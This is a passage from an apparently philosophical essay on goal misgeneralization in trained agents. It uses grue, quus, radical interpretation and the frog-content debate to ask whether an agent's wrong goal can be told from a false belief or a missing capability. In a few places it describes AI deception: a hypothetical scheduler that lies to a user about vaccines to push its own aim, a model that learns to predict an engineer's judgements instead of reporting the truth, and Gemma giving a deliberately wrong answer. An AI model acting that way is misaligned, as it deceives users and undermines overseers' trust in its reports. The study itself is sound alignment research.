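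There are two ways to doubt that training behaviour settles which goal the agent had, one mild and one radical. The mild doubt is that the agent had a definite goal, but nobody could have known which one from its training behaviour. The radical doubt is that no fact about the agent made one goal its own rather than another. A better experiment might answer the mild doubt, but if the radical doubt is right, there is no fact for an experiment to discover. Each doubt has a well-known counterpart in philosophy.

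### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the milder problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954). Suppose every emerald examined so far is green. This seems good evidence that all emeralds are green, including those still in the ground. Now call a thing *grue* if it is examined before 1 January 2030 and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is also grue, so the same observations seem to support the claim that all emeralds are grue, which implies that an emerald first examined in 2030 will be blue.

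Nobody believes this, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it. One objection is that the definition of "grue" mentions a date and that of "green" does not, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains that this depends on which words one starts with. Let *bleen* things be blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as "grue if examined before 2030, and otherwise bleen".

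Goodman's puzzle is about which prediction the evidence supports. A buried emerald has a colour even if no one can justify a belief about what that colour is.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains the more radical problem. Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" she has always meant *quus*:

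*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

All her past answers fit both functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) stresses that the sceptic allows her perfect access to every relevant fact about her past behaviour and her mind. If she still cannot find a fact that made her mean plus, the sceptic concludes that there is none.

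She might say that she learned a general rule, such as counting two piles together. The sceptic can then ask what made "count" mean counting rather than an operation that gives different results for large piles. Choosing the shorter description does not help her either, because simplicity may be a reason to believe one hypothesis over another, but the sceptic doubts that anything makes either of them true. Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable", and looked for an account of meaning that would avoid it.

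### Three goals that fit the training levels

The CoinRun agent's training record fits at least three goals. This table gives the place that an agent with each goal would head for if it always recognized coins:

| Goal | Training level | Level made before the test, coin in the middle | Test level, coin in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | Right end | Coin | Coin |
| Reach the right end | Right end | Right end | Right end |
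| Reach the coin in levels made before the test, the right end afterwards | Right end | Coin | Right end |

The last goal is the counterpart of grue. An agent that had it would have wanted the coin throughout training, and would have run past the coin in the test without any change of goal. Its designers would have been wrong about what it was going to do, but nothing would have misgeneralized. (The episode would still meet Langosco and colleagues' definition.)

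The agent cannot see when someone made a level, but it would not need to, because running right achieves this goal in every ordinary training level and every test level.

Saying that the agent's goal generalized *wrongly* requires a standard for generalizing it correctly. Kripke's sceptic asks for the same kind of standard when the woman says that 125 continues what she was doing before. The designers wanted the agent to reach the coin, so their intentions provide a standard, but they don't show that the agent ever had that goal.

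### Two kinds of ambiguity in rewards

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the task of inferring from an agent's behaviour which reward function it is maximizing. Infinitely many reward functions may fit the same behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two reasons for this.

Amin and Singh call one kind of ambiguity *representational unidentifiability*. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which behaviour is best. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for being in four places give the same incentives as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which result from subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 3. A reward that is the same everywhere is also consistent with any behaviour, because it makes all behaviours equally good. No experiment can remove these ambiguities,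 but Amin and Singh consider them superficial.

*Experimental unidentifiability* arises when two reward functions give different incentives but the agent's behaviour in its surroundings fits both. In one example, an agent in a grid always takes a shortest path to square *x*. Only *x* may be rewarding, or square *y* may also carry a smaller reward and lie on the way. An experimenter can find out by moving the walls. In one arrangement, the agent prefers *y* when it is at most 4 steps away and *x* is at least 11. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a fifth, this preference implies that *y* is worth at least 0.8<sup>7</sup>, or about 21%, as much as *x*.

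Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely choose where each action leads can remove the experimental ambiguity to any desired precision. The experimenter offers choices between pairs of places until the best and worst are known, then compares each remaining place with a gamble between those two. If the agent is indifferent between a place and a gamble with a 30% chance of the best and a 70% chance of the worst, that place is worth 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each comparison halves the range of possible values, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of *d*/ε, where *d* is the number of places and ε is the permitted error.

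The ambiguity between the coin and the right end is experimental in this sense, and moving the coin was the sort of experiment that can reduce it. This eases the mild doubt, but the proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally for the same reward function in every environment. Like Kenton and colleagues' test, the procedure could therefore misidentify the goal of an agent that wanted coins but failed to get them.

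### A proof that training can leave the goal open

The designers cannot always test every situation that matters. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove what can go wrong when training does not distinguish between two objectives. They define a training environment as having *goal-environment ambiguity* between two objectives if the same policies are optimal for both in every training situation. An objective *substantially diverges* from the training objective if, in some situation, every policy that is optimal for it does very badly on the training objective.

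Suppose the training method might produce any agent that behaves optimally in all the training situations. If those situations are ambiguous between the training objective and another that substantially diverges from it, the method may produce an agent that pursues the other objective in new situations. To prove this, consider an agent that behaves optimally for the other objective everywhere. Its behaviour in the training situations is also optimal for the training objective, so the method might produce it. In the situation where the objectives diverge, it does very badly on the training objective.

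Friedl and colleagues apply this to training an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers cannot observe. In one of their examples, a system learns from an engineer's labels to say whether computer code is correct. Even if every label is right, the system may learn either to report whether the code works or to predict what the engineer would say. The two policies give the same answers until the code has a flaw that the engineer would miss. The problem is worse if the engineer makes mistakes during training that the system can predict, because an optimal system will then repeat them.

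The theorem establishes only that such a failure is possible. It applies when the training method is *indifferent* between agents that do equally well in training, meaning that, as far as the developers know, it could produce any of them. It does not apply if the developers know that their method favours honest systems, or if the method uses evidence from inside the network as well as its behaviour.

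Training behaviour also does little to separate a wrong goal from a missing capability. Friedl and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent behaves optimally for some other objective in the new situation. They intend this to exclude failures that come only from a lack of capability, but they would also need to limit what counts as an objective. Without a limit, even an agent stuck in a corner behaves optimally for an objective that rewards staying there. Similarly, an agent whose goal is to collect coins, but which misses them, behaves optimally for the objective of reaching the right-hand end of the level.

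The result supports the mild doubt but not the radical one. It compares agents that behave alike in training but would behave differently elsewhere. That difference already exists during training, although nobody could see it by watching them train.

### Entrenched words and natural properties

Goodman's answer to the puzzle about emeralds was that people have used "green" in many successful predictions and have hardly ever used "grue". He called "green" better *entrenched*. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, the one with the better entrenched words overrides the other. This excludes the goal that changes with the date of the test, since nobody describes goals that way. But "coin" and "right" are both familiar words. Goodman called conflicting hypotheses *nonprojectible* when both have support and neither overrides the other, as is the case here, so his rules do not settle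 whether the goal was the coin or the right end.

Entrenchment also depends on the history of human language. That history may give people good reason to expect one thing rather than another, but the CoinRun network learned from images and rewards, without any words, so it would have been the same if its designers had spoken a language with a single word for the third goal.

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), David Lewis tried to answer this with facts about the world instead of facts about language. He argued that some properties are more *natural* than others, meaning that the things that have them really resemble one another. Cases of adding resemble one another in a way that cases of quadding do not, because the definition of quaddition joins two different procedures with an "or". When someone's behaviour fits both functions, Lewis held that the more natural one is the better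 candidate for what they intend.

Naturalness also counts against the goal with a date in it and, unlike entrenchment, could do so whatever language people spoke. It does not clearly rank the other two goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* treats being made entirely of carbon dioxide molecules as more natural than being a cappuccino. By that standard, a direction in space may be more natural than a coin in a video game, which would favour "reach the right end". But it would favour that goal for every agent with the same training record, including one that would have turned back for a coin in the middle of the level. Naturalness can therefore help, at most, to choose between goals that fit both the training record and what the agent would do.

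Another objection, from Paul Boghossian, is that no obvious notion of naturalness covers both properties, such as green, and mathematical functions, such as addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people usually know what they mean without inferring it from facts about naturalness. This last objection has less force here, because a game agent makes no claims about its own goals that anyone needs to respect.

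### What the network tends to learn

A more direct reply is based on the learner's *inductive biases*, which are the tendencies of any system that learns from examples to pick up some of the patterns that fit the examples rather than others. Langosco and colleagues think goal misgeneralization depends mostly on these biases. They expect agents to learn a proxy when it uses simpler features than the intended goal, or when it gives the agent more frequent guidance.

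In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then tested it in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The target's colour and shape had always appeared together in training, and neither is an odd or unfamiliar property. The agent went for the yellow gem in 89% of 102 attempts, excluding those in which the red line was on its way to the gem. Neither entrenchment nor naturalness gives an obvious reason to expect it to favour colour.

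A bias can even outweigh some evidence. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese. Like the agents in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' corner game, these agents kept using a corner as a proxy until the cheese could appear anywhere in quite a large region around that corner.

Inductive bias is a good answer to the claim that all goals that fit the training record are equally likely. It also offers a way around Friedl and colleagues' theorem, because a training method with a strong, known bias favours some of those goals over others. But researchers have to discover these biases by experiment, and what is simple for a network may seem bizarre to a person.

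The biases explain which behaviour the agent learns, but not whether that behaviour expresses a goal or a mistake. A bias towards colour would explain the maze agent's behaviour if the agent had come to want yellow things. It would also explain the behaviour if the agent wanted the line but had learned to recognize it by colour, and so mistook the gem for the line.

### What the agent would have done before the test

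The best reply to the radical doubt is that the agent already had dispositions covering situations that nobody had tried. If Langosco and colleagues had put the coin in mid-level a day before the test, the same network would have received the same kind of image and would generally have run past the coin. If the agent had had the goal with a date in it, and could recognize the coin, it would have gone to it. That goal therefore fits every training episode but not the agent's dispositions.

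One could repair it by replacing the date with something visible, so that the goal is to reach the coin when it lies at the right end and to reach the right end otherwise. This goal leads to the same place as "reach the right end" in every level. By Amin and Singh's standard, the two goals are different ways of writing the same reward function.

Kripke rejected dispositions as an account of what people mean, partly because a person's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so large that a person would die before adding them. The philosopher Simon Blackburn replied that a glass can be disposed to break on a distant planet even if it could never get there. Boghossian answered that the glass could stay the same on that planet, but a person would need an impossibly large brain to add such numbers.

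The CoinRun agent is more like the glass. If each of the 4,096 pixels in its input image has 24 bits of colour, the number of possible images is finite, at 2<sup>98,304</sup>. Nobody could show the agent all of them, but the trained network assigns definite probabilities to the possible moves for each one. There is therefore a fact about how the agent would respond to each image, so the radical doubt is wrong if it is about the agent's behaviour.

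Kripke's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that systematic mistakes become impossible if what people mean is whatever they are disposed to answer. Someone who regularly forgets to carry, and so gives 52 for 37 plus 25 like the cash register, would be correctly computing an unusual function. Defining an agent's goal by its dispositions would likewise rule out the missed-coin reading without any evidence against it.

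Jared Warren (2020) tries to allow for error by counting only a person's stable dispositions in *normal* situations, where nothing interferes with their thinking. This would exclude answers that someone gives when drunk or exhausted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a person who meets these conditions could still mean a different function from the one their answers fit, and so be answering wrongly, unless the definition of "normal" already specifies what the person means.

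For the CoinRun agent, whether a level with a coin in the middle is normal depends on whether the agent can still recognize the coin in that unfamiliar position. If it can't, the level is not normal, and running past the coin is little evidence of what the agent wants. If it can, the level is normal, and running past the coin is evidence that the agent does not want it. A complete list of the agent's responses would not settle which is the case, as with the machine in Dennett's footnote. Someone who thinks that only dispositions can make a goal the agent's own should conclude that there is no further fact to find, while someone who thinks that goals are inner states can hold that there is a further fact that behaviour alone does not reveal.

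## Whether a wrong goal can be told from a false belief

Even a complete list of the CoinRun agent's responses would not show whether its goal is to reach the right-hand end of the level or to get a coin that it fails to detect. People's actions are ambiguous in the same way. Someone who takes an umbrella out on a grey morning may expect rain and want to stay dry, or may expect sun and want shade. A *belief-desire pair* is a set of beliefs and a set of goals that together explain a piece of behaviour, and most behaviour fits many such pairs. An observer who knew either the beliefs or the goals could work out the other, but observers usually start with neither.

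### Two unknowns in every choice

Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, describes a choice as the result of two unknowns, how much a person values the possible outcomes and how likely she thinks each of them is. He credits the philosopher Frank Ramsey with a way to find both from choices alone. Suppose a woman would rather go to Rome than to Oslo, and an experimenter offers her a choice of two bets. One sends her to Rome if some event happens and to Oslo if it does not, and the other swaps the cities. If she has no preference between the bets, she must think the event is as likely as not. The experimenter can learn this without knowing how much she likes either city. The experimenter can then use this event in further bets to measure how much she values other things, and use those values to measure her other beliefs.

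The method works only for someone who consistently chooses the bet that is best given her own beliefs and desires. Davidson thinks some such rationality is required, because if a person's choices departed too far from it, talk of her beliefs and desires would stop making sense. She also has to understand the bets, so an interpreter who does not know her language faces a third unknown, the meaning of her words.

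Davidson calls interpreting a speaker from scratch *radical interpretation*. His approach relies on a *principle of charity*, under which the interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and consistent. As Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, this assumption holds beliefs fixed while the interpreter works out meaning.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how his parts work and how they would respond in other circumstances. This person must work out what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean from these facts. Lewis asks what makes one answer correct, not how anyone could find it in practice. Two of his six principles matter most here. The *Rationalization Principle* requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons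 for what he does. Ideally, his action has the highest expected value given those beliefs and desires. Lewis's version of the principle of charity requires that Karl believe and desire what he ought to by our standards, allowing for his history. We should therefore attribute to him even the errors we would have made on his evidence.

### A coin in cell 4

Suppose a corridor has ten cells, with a wall at cell 10. The coin was always at the wall in training, but in the test it is in cell 4. The agent starts the test in cell 7, three steps from both the coin and the wall. It cannot see a coin until it reaches the coin's cell.

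Suppose it values only the coin, wants to reach it in as few steps as possible, and gives probability *p* to its being at the wall and 1 − *p* to its being in cell 4. If it looks in the wrong place first, it has to walk six more steps to the other. The expected number of steps is

- right first: 3*p* + 9(1 − *p*) = 9 − 6*p*
- left first: 3(1 − *p*) + 9*p* = 3 + 6*p*.

Going right is better whenever *p* is above one half. With *p* = 0.6, going right takes 5.4 steps on average, compared with 6.6 for going left. The agent therefore walks right, taking the same three steps to the wall as an agent that values the wall and not coins.

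Starting the agent in a different cell may help tell a wrong goal from a false belief. If it starts in cell *s*, between the coin and the wall, the coin-seeker goes right only if *p* is greater than (10 − *s*)/6.

| Starting cell | Coin-seeker, *p* = 0.6 | Coin-seeker, *p* = 0.9 | Wall-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Right | Right | Right |
| 6 | Left | Right | Right |
| 5 | Left | Right | Right |

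Starting in cell 6 distinguishes the less confident coin-seeker from a wall-seeker, but the more confident one still behaves like a wall-seeker. Its behaviour at the wall is better evidence, because a coin-seeker that finds nothing there should turn round and walk back to cell 4, while a wall-seeker should stay. This assumes that the coin-seeker can tell that the cell is empty and can revise its belief.

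Ramsey's approach suggests another test. The episode ends after three steps, and a side door is placed three steps from the start, so the agent cannot try both the door and the wall. In earlier episodes, the agent has found a coin behind the door a known share of the time. A coin-seeker with *p* = 0.9 should switch to the door once that share rises above 90%, so the switching point measures its belief. If an agent has learned that there is always a coin behind the door and still goes to the wall, it probably does not want coins.

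Without such tests, Lewis's Rationalization Principle does not settle which explanation is right, because under either one the agent does what is best by its own beliefs and desires. His Principle of Charity favours the false-belief explanation, since the coin had always been at the wall and anyone with the same history might make the mistake of expecting it there. But Lewis also assumes that Karl and his interpreters share some basic values, and he designed the principle for persons. A human player who had earned points only from coins would presumably want coins. Nobody knows whether a network trained on the same levels would come to want what a human player wants, so charity gives only weak support to the false-belief explanation.

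In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis adds that one should interpret Karl as a member of his kind. He imagines a common model of pocket calculator in which a certain electrical state means that register 17 holds the number 6099241494. One defective calculator can enter this state, but the state no longer plays its usual role there. Lewis says it still means that register 17 holds the number, because of what it does in the other calculators. On this view, an agent could have a goal or belief that its own behaviour does not reveal.

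This is hard to apply to CoinRun. Agents trained only with the coin at the end may all share the failure, so comparing them does not help. Agents trained on varied levels collect coins, but their networks may work quite differently inside. Lewis allows that a kind might contain only Karl and versions of him in other circumstances. If the choice of kind remains unclear, or several interpretations tie for best, he accepts that Karl's attitudes are to that extent indeterminate.

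Davidson likens such leftover choices to a choice between units of measurement, but they trouble Lewis more. He grants that interpretations can tie when none fits perfectly, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But if someone proved that two very different interpretations of Karl satisfied every known principle perfectly, Lewis would conclude that a principle was missing. He offers this as a creed and doesn't argue for it.

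### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that simplicity cannot serve as the missing principle. They discuss machines that learn human preferences by watching people, but the mathematics applies to any agent.

They divide an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's false beliefs, biases and limitations. The coin-seeker in the corridor therefore has a reward for coins and a planner that sends it to look for them in the wrong place.

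Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, so observing more of its behaviour cannot help. This makes the ambiguity harder to resolve than the one Amin and Singh resolved by moving an optimal agent between environments, or the one between grue-like goals, which predict different behaviour in some situations.

The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces the policy, which proves the theorem. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any goal. If an assistant has to act on someone's unknown reward function, then whatever it does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

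One would expect a preference for simple explanations to remove the silly planners. These are some of the pairs that fit an agent that always walks right in the corridor:

| What the planner does | What the agent wants |
|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and walks right | Nothing: every reward is 0 |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | To walk right: 1 point for each step right, 0 for any other move |
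| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Not to walk right: −1 point for each step right, 0 for any other move |
| Does the reverse of what the coin-seeker's planner would do with the same reward | To avoid coins |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three of these *degenerate*. The last reverses both the planner and the reward in the coin-seeker's pair. Its planner acts on a dislike of coins exactly as the original planner acts on a liking for them, so the two reversals cancel and the agent still walks right.

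Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. Suppose the shortest program for an agent's policy is 10,000 bits long, and that each simple conversion below adds at most 50 bits. Running a planner on its reward produces the policy, so no planner-reward pair that yields this policy can be shorter than 9,950 bits. Otherwise, the pair plus the conversion would be a program for the policy shorter than 10,000 bits. Adding a line such as "ignore the reward and do this" to the policy turns it into a degenerate pair of at most 10,050 bits. The degenerate pairs are therefore within 100 bits of the simplest possible explanation, however complicated the agent is. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds at most 50 bits, so simplicity barely distinguishes an agent that wants coins from one that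 wants to avoid them.

This shows that the degenerate pairs are about as simple as any, but it doesn't show that the right pair is more complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is for human beings, though they present this as a conjecture. A reasonable account of someone's preferences has to specify how large each bias is, as well as which biases exist. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about which choices are rational also differ between cultures, and people sometimes revise their own, so choosing one account adds information that the behaviour does not contain. Centuries of work on rationality have produced no simple rule for separating preferences from mistakes.

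The conjecture has less support for a game agent, whose mistakes may be few and regular. "It wants coins and looks for them on the right" might be a very short description. But the reversed pair would be almost as short, so simplicity alone would still not be enough to choose between them.

Description length always depends on the language used, and a language that abbreviates the right pair to a single "0" would make that pair the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that conversions like adding a minus sign have short programs. This seems fair, since designing a language to favour the right pair would require already knowing which pair was right.

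### Assumptions that would settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. People often agree about what someone wants and when they are mistaken, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, meaning views about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observing behaviour cannot supply these views, a limit they compare to David Hume's point that facts do not by themselves establish what ought to be.

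Lewis's principles are assumptions of this kind. The Rationalization Principle rules out a planner that always picks what the agent likes least. It is less effective at ruling out an agent that wants nothing, because when every action has the same value, each is among the best. The Principle of Charity is needed to rule out that agent, and also one whose only goal is to make each of the moves it makes.

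A common assumption in machine learning is that the agent usually chooses well and that its errors are random. This rules out an agent that seeks coins while wanting to avoid them, but a method that relies on it will mistake a consistent error for a different goal, as MEG does. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a more flexible approach, which starts with a planner that makes random errors and adjusts it to fit the systematic ones. A related approach learns the planner from tasks where the agent's reward is already known, then uses it to infer the reward in other tasks. Everitt and colleagues' separate tests of a model's abilities are similar. These methods depend on the agent planning the same way in both sets of tasks.

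Assuming that the agent recognizes any coin in plain view would be enough to decide between a wrong goal and a missed coin, but the missed-coin explanation is that this assumption is false.

The theorem limits what researchers can infer from an agent's behaviour alone, but they can also study its internals. If they could change the reward inside an agent and leave the planner alone, an agent that ignores its reward would behave as before, while one that maximizes it would act differently. This is easy with a car's navigation system, where anyone can type in a new address. With a trained network, researchers would first have to assume which part is the reward, but they could test that assumption by checking whether changes to that part redirect the agent sensibly in many different situations.

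### The agent that followed its partner

The same doubt applies to the agent that followed its partner around the coloured spheres. It may have wanted to follow its partner, or it may have wanted points and wrongly trusted its partner as a guide. *Goal Misgeneralization* points out that the agent could observe its penalties, so it could in principle have realized that it was visiting the wrong places.

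How much this shows depends on how we assume the agent's trust works. Suppose an agent wants points and starts out 99% sure that its partner is a good guide. Following a good guide brings a penalty at 2% of the spheres, because the agent sometimes makes mistakes, and following a bad one brings a penalty at 80%. Each penalty then divides the odds that the guide is good by 40. The odds fall from 99 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1 after one penalty, and after two they are about 16 to 1 against the guide. To still give the guide even odds after five penalties, the agent would have had to start with odds of about 100 million to 1 in its favour. An agent that keeps following the guide through a long run of penalties is therefore not a rational points-seeker with an ordinary amount of trust.

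But the agent may have received the penalties as input without having learned what they meant. Following the partner would rarely have brought a penalty in training, so the agent had little chance to learn that penalties can be evidence against trusting its partner. It might want points but have no way of doubting its partner, and so never stop following it. That would be a capability failure, and the visible penalties do not rule it out.

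The training also affects what "wanting to follow" could mean. The partner sometimes disappeared partway through an episode, and the agent then continued in the order it had seen. An agent that only wanted to be near its partner would have had no reason to do that. *Goal Misgeneralization* accordingly lists the unintended goal as imitating the demonstration. The agent was also trained, as a separate task, to predict its partner's relative position. This task did not reward following, but it probably made the partner's position easy for the network to use.

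An experimenter could first test the agent alone. If it ignores penalties there as well, it probably cannot use them, and its behaviour with the bad guide is weak evidence about its goal. If it does respond to penalties when alone, the experimenter could then remove the bad guide halfway through an episode. An agent whose goal is points should then start exploring, while one whose goal is to imitate should keep repeating the wrong order. But an agent that keeps repeating the wrong order might instead have learned to use penalties only in episodes that never had a guide.

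*Goal Misgeneralization* also imagines a case with much clearer evidence. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, an AI scheduler learns to book restaurant tables for a woman. When she asks for a video call during the pandemic, the scheduler tries to talk her into going to a restaurant and falsely tells her that vaccinated people cannot catch the disease. If it had only misjudged what she wanted, it would have had no reason to argue once she told it. Its attempt to change her mind suggests that it understood her wishes and was pursuing something else.

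### Why language models are harder to read than animals

Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triangle, in which knowing any two helps to predict the third. Observers can usually guess an animal's desires, because feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations. If a hungry dog walks past a covered dish of meat, it probably does not know that the meat is there. Nobody has a comparable list for language models. Smith and colleagues compare saying that a model wants to reduce its training loss, the measure of error that training minimizes, to saying that every animal wants to maximize its genetic fitness, which one does not expect animals to think about. Observers are often unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs.

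A model's beliefs also depend on context much more than an animal's do, and may change with its task. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very difficult to make Gemini give up this identity. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They also gave it fictional roles from MASK, an honesty test in which one scenario casts the model as a secret service agent questioned by the president. When they told it that it could stop role-playing, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again. They think this suggests that the first prompt changed what the model believed about itself, while the MASK prompts gave it a part to play. If so, a false statement about its identity would be an honest mistake after the first prompt but fiction after a MASK prompt.

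Davidson proposed holding belief steady, and one could try to do this by training a chosen belief into the model. Researchers generate documents in which some claim is true and train the model on them. Smith and colleagues report that the model does not always adopt the belief, especially if the belief is implausible. To check whether it has, researchers have to interpret the model's behaviour in much the same way as before.

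Davidson's third unknown also applies here. He based interpretation on the sentences a speaker holds true, which honest assertion can reveal, but a model's sentence may be an assertion, a line in a role or an attempt to follow instructions. People's actions help show what they believe. Someone who says that a bridge is safe but takes a longer route to avoid it probably does not believe it. If a model that only converses contradicts itself, the observer just has two statements to choose between. Smith and colleagues suggest that models that act, for instance by writing and running code, may give clearer evidence, but warn that realistic settings also bring more rival explanations.

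In one example from Smith and colleagues, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that a correct answer would help build a biological weapon, and demands a single-letter reply. Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then added that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. Smith and colleagues think it was probably trying to refuse within the required format, because a model that meant to deceive the user would not have announced it. They also mention that it may have wanted to deceive but been unable to suppress the disclaimer, which would make the failed deception a capability failure. An experimenter could test this by checking whether Gemma can keep a secret when it has an ordinary reason to, as in a guessing game. If it can, inability is a much less likely explanation for the disclaimer.

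## What a goal is about when the agent follows a perceptual cue

Even when an animal's drive is familiar, it can be hard to say exactly what the animal wants. A hungry frog flicks out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving that passes. In the wild, this usually gets it a fly, but it also snaps at a pellet if an experimenter sends one past. The frog may want flies and have mistaken the pellet for one, or it may want anything small, dark and moving, in which case it made no mistake.

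The frog responds to a *cue*, a small, dark, moving appearance that normally indicates the *target*, a fly. If the frog's goal is the target, snapping at a pellet is a capability failure. If its goal is the cue, the frog got what it wanted, and the snap is a goal failure by the standard of anyone who hoped it would feed itself. The frog is a standard example in the philosophy of mind for asking what makes an inner state represent one thing rather than another.

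### How function makes error possible

The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that, on this theory, a state could never be mistaken. If someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat, her inner state would represent "cat or crumpled paper", so she would be right. The frog's signal would likewise mean "fly or pellet".

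*Teleological* theories avoid this by appealing to function. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped ancestral animals survive, so pumping is the heart's function. A heart that stops still has that function but fails to perform it. Similarly, a state with the function of representing flies could misrepresent a pellet as a fly. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), which asks how language models' internal states could refer to things, notes that the need to account for such errors is part of the reason philosophers add a system's history to their theories.

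The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that function does not settle the frog's case. If the small, dark, moving things in the frog's habitat were always flies, then snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things were equally useful, and whether the frog errs depends on how someone describes the function. The usual reply is that only properties that helped cause the selection count, which is why thumping is not a function of the heart. But both properties count in the frog's case, because the fly's look triggered the tongue and its nourishment kept the frog alive.

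### Three verdicts on the frog

Fred Dretske's "Misrepresentation" (1986) discusses ocean bacteria whose tiny internal magnets steer them towards magnetic north. This leads them down into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. The magnets then seem to have misinformed the bacteria about where oxygen was low, but one could equally say that the magnets' function is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field, which they did correctly. Adding a sense for light would not settle the question, because the function could then be to indicate "magnetic north or dim light". Dretske concluded that a creature definitely represents the target only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it, so that there is no fixed list of cues. He later relaxed this requirement.

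Ruth Millikan determines what a signal means by looking at its *consumer*, the system that uses it. The frog's prey-catching system uses the visual signal to feed the frog, and in ancestral frogs this worked only when there was food where the frog snapped. Millikan therefore takes the signal to mean "frog food". Karen Neander looks at what the detector responds to. A frog's eyes and brain cannot detect nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured them for detecting it. Neander therefore takes the signal to mean "something small, dark and moving". Her account still allows the frog to make mistakes, as when a frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, tries to catch an experimenter's hand or its own limbs.

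| Theory | What the signal represents | Frog snaps at a pellet | Brain-damaged frog snaps at its own leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske (1986) | Nothing definite, unless the frog can keep learning new cues | No definite error | No definite error |
| Millikan | Frog food | Error | Error |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | No error | Error |

These are theories of the frog's signal, and the frog's goal could be something else. A frog might correctly see something small and dark, want food, and snap because such things are usually edible. David Papineau's theory starts with desires instead, and on it a desire is for whatever effect led selection to favour it. For a hungry animal, that would be getting food. But Papineau doubts that the question has a definite answer for creatures without separate beliefs and desires, and frogs may be among them.

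Paul Pietroski's objection to Millikan shows that selection can reward something very different from what guides behaviour. He imagines colour-blind creatures called kimu, some of which acquire a mutation that lets them see red. They enjoy it, so they climb a hill every morning to look at the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's inner state means "no snorf here". Yet if someone plants a red flag among the snorf, the kimu will eagerly walk towards it. Millikan accepts this consequence, and Carolyn Price defends it by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than looking at something red. Still, anyone trying to predict where the kimu will go next should assume that they like red.

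None of these theories has won general agreement. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, which offers its own solution, describes a consensus that no earlier proposal is convincing.

### The yellow gem and the red line

The frog's case closely resembles that of a maze agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the agent went to the gem in 89% of the attempts they counted. Its goal may have been to reach yellow things, which would make this a goal failure, or it may have been to reach the line and the agent misidentified the gem as the line, which would make this a capability failure.

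The frog's case suggests another possibility, that the agent's goal is not specifically about color or shape. The agent learned to approach something that was always both yellow and a line, and perhaps nothing about the agent determines which feature mattered.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the game shrinks each image before the agent receives it, and that in a sample of mazes this erased the line about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose the two objects disappear independently, and an agent that sees neither is equally likely to reach either one first. An agent that liked both equally and went to whichever it could see would reach the gem first about 65% of the time. An agent that ignored red lines would do so about 90% of the time. The reported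 89% is therefore still evidence that the agent favoured the gem, but weaker evidence than it first appears.

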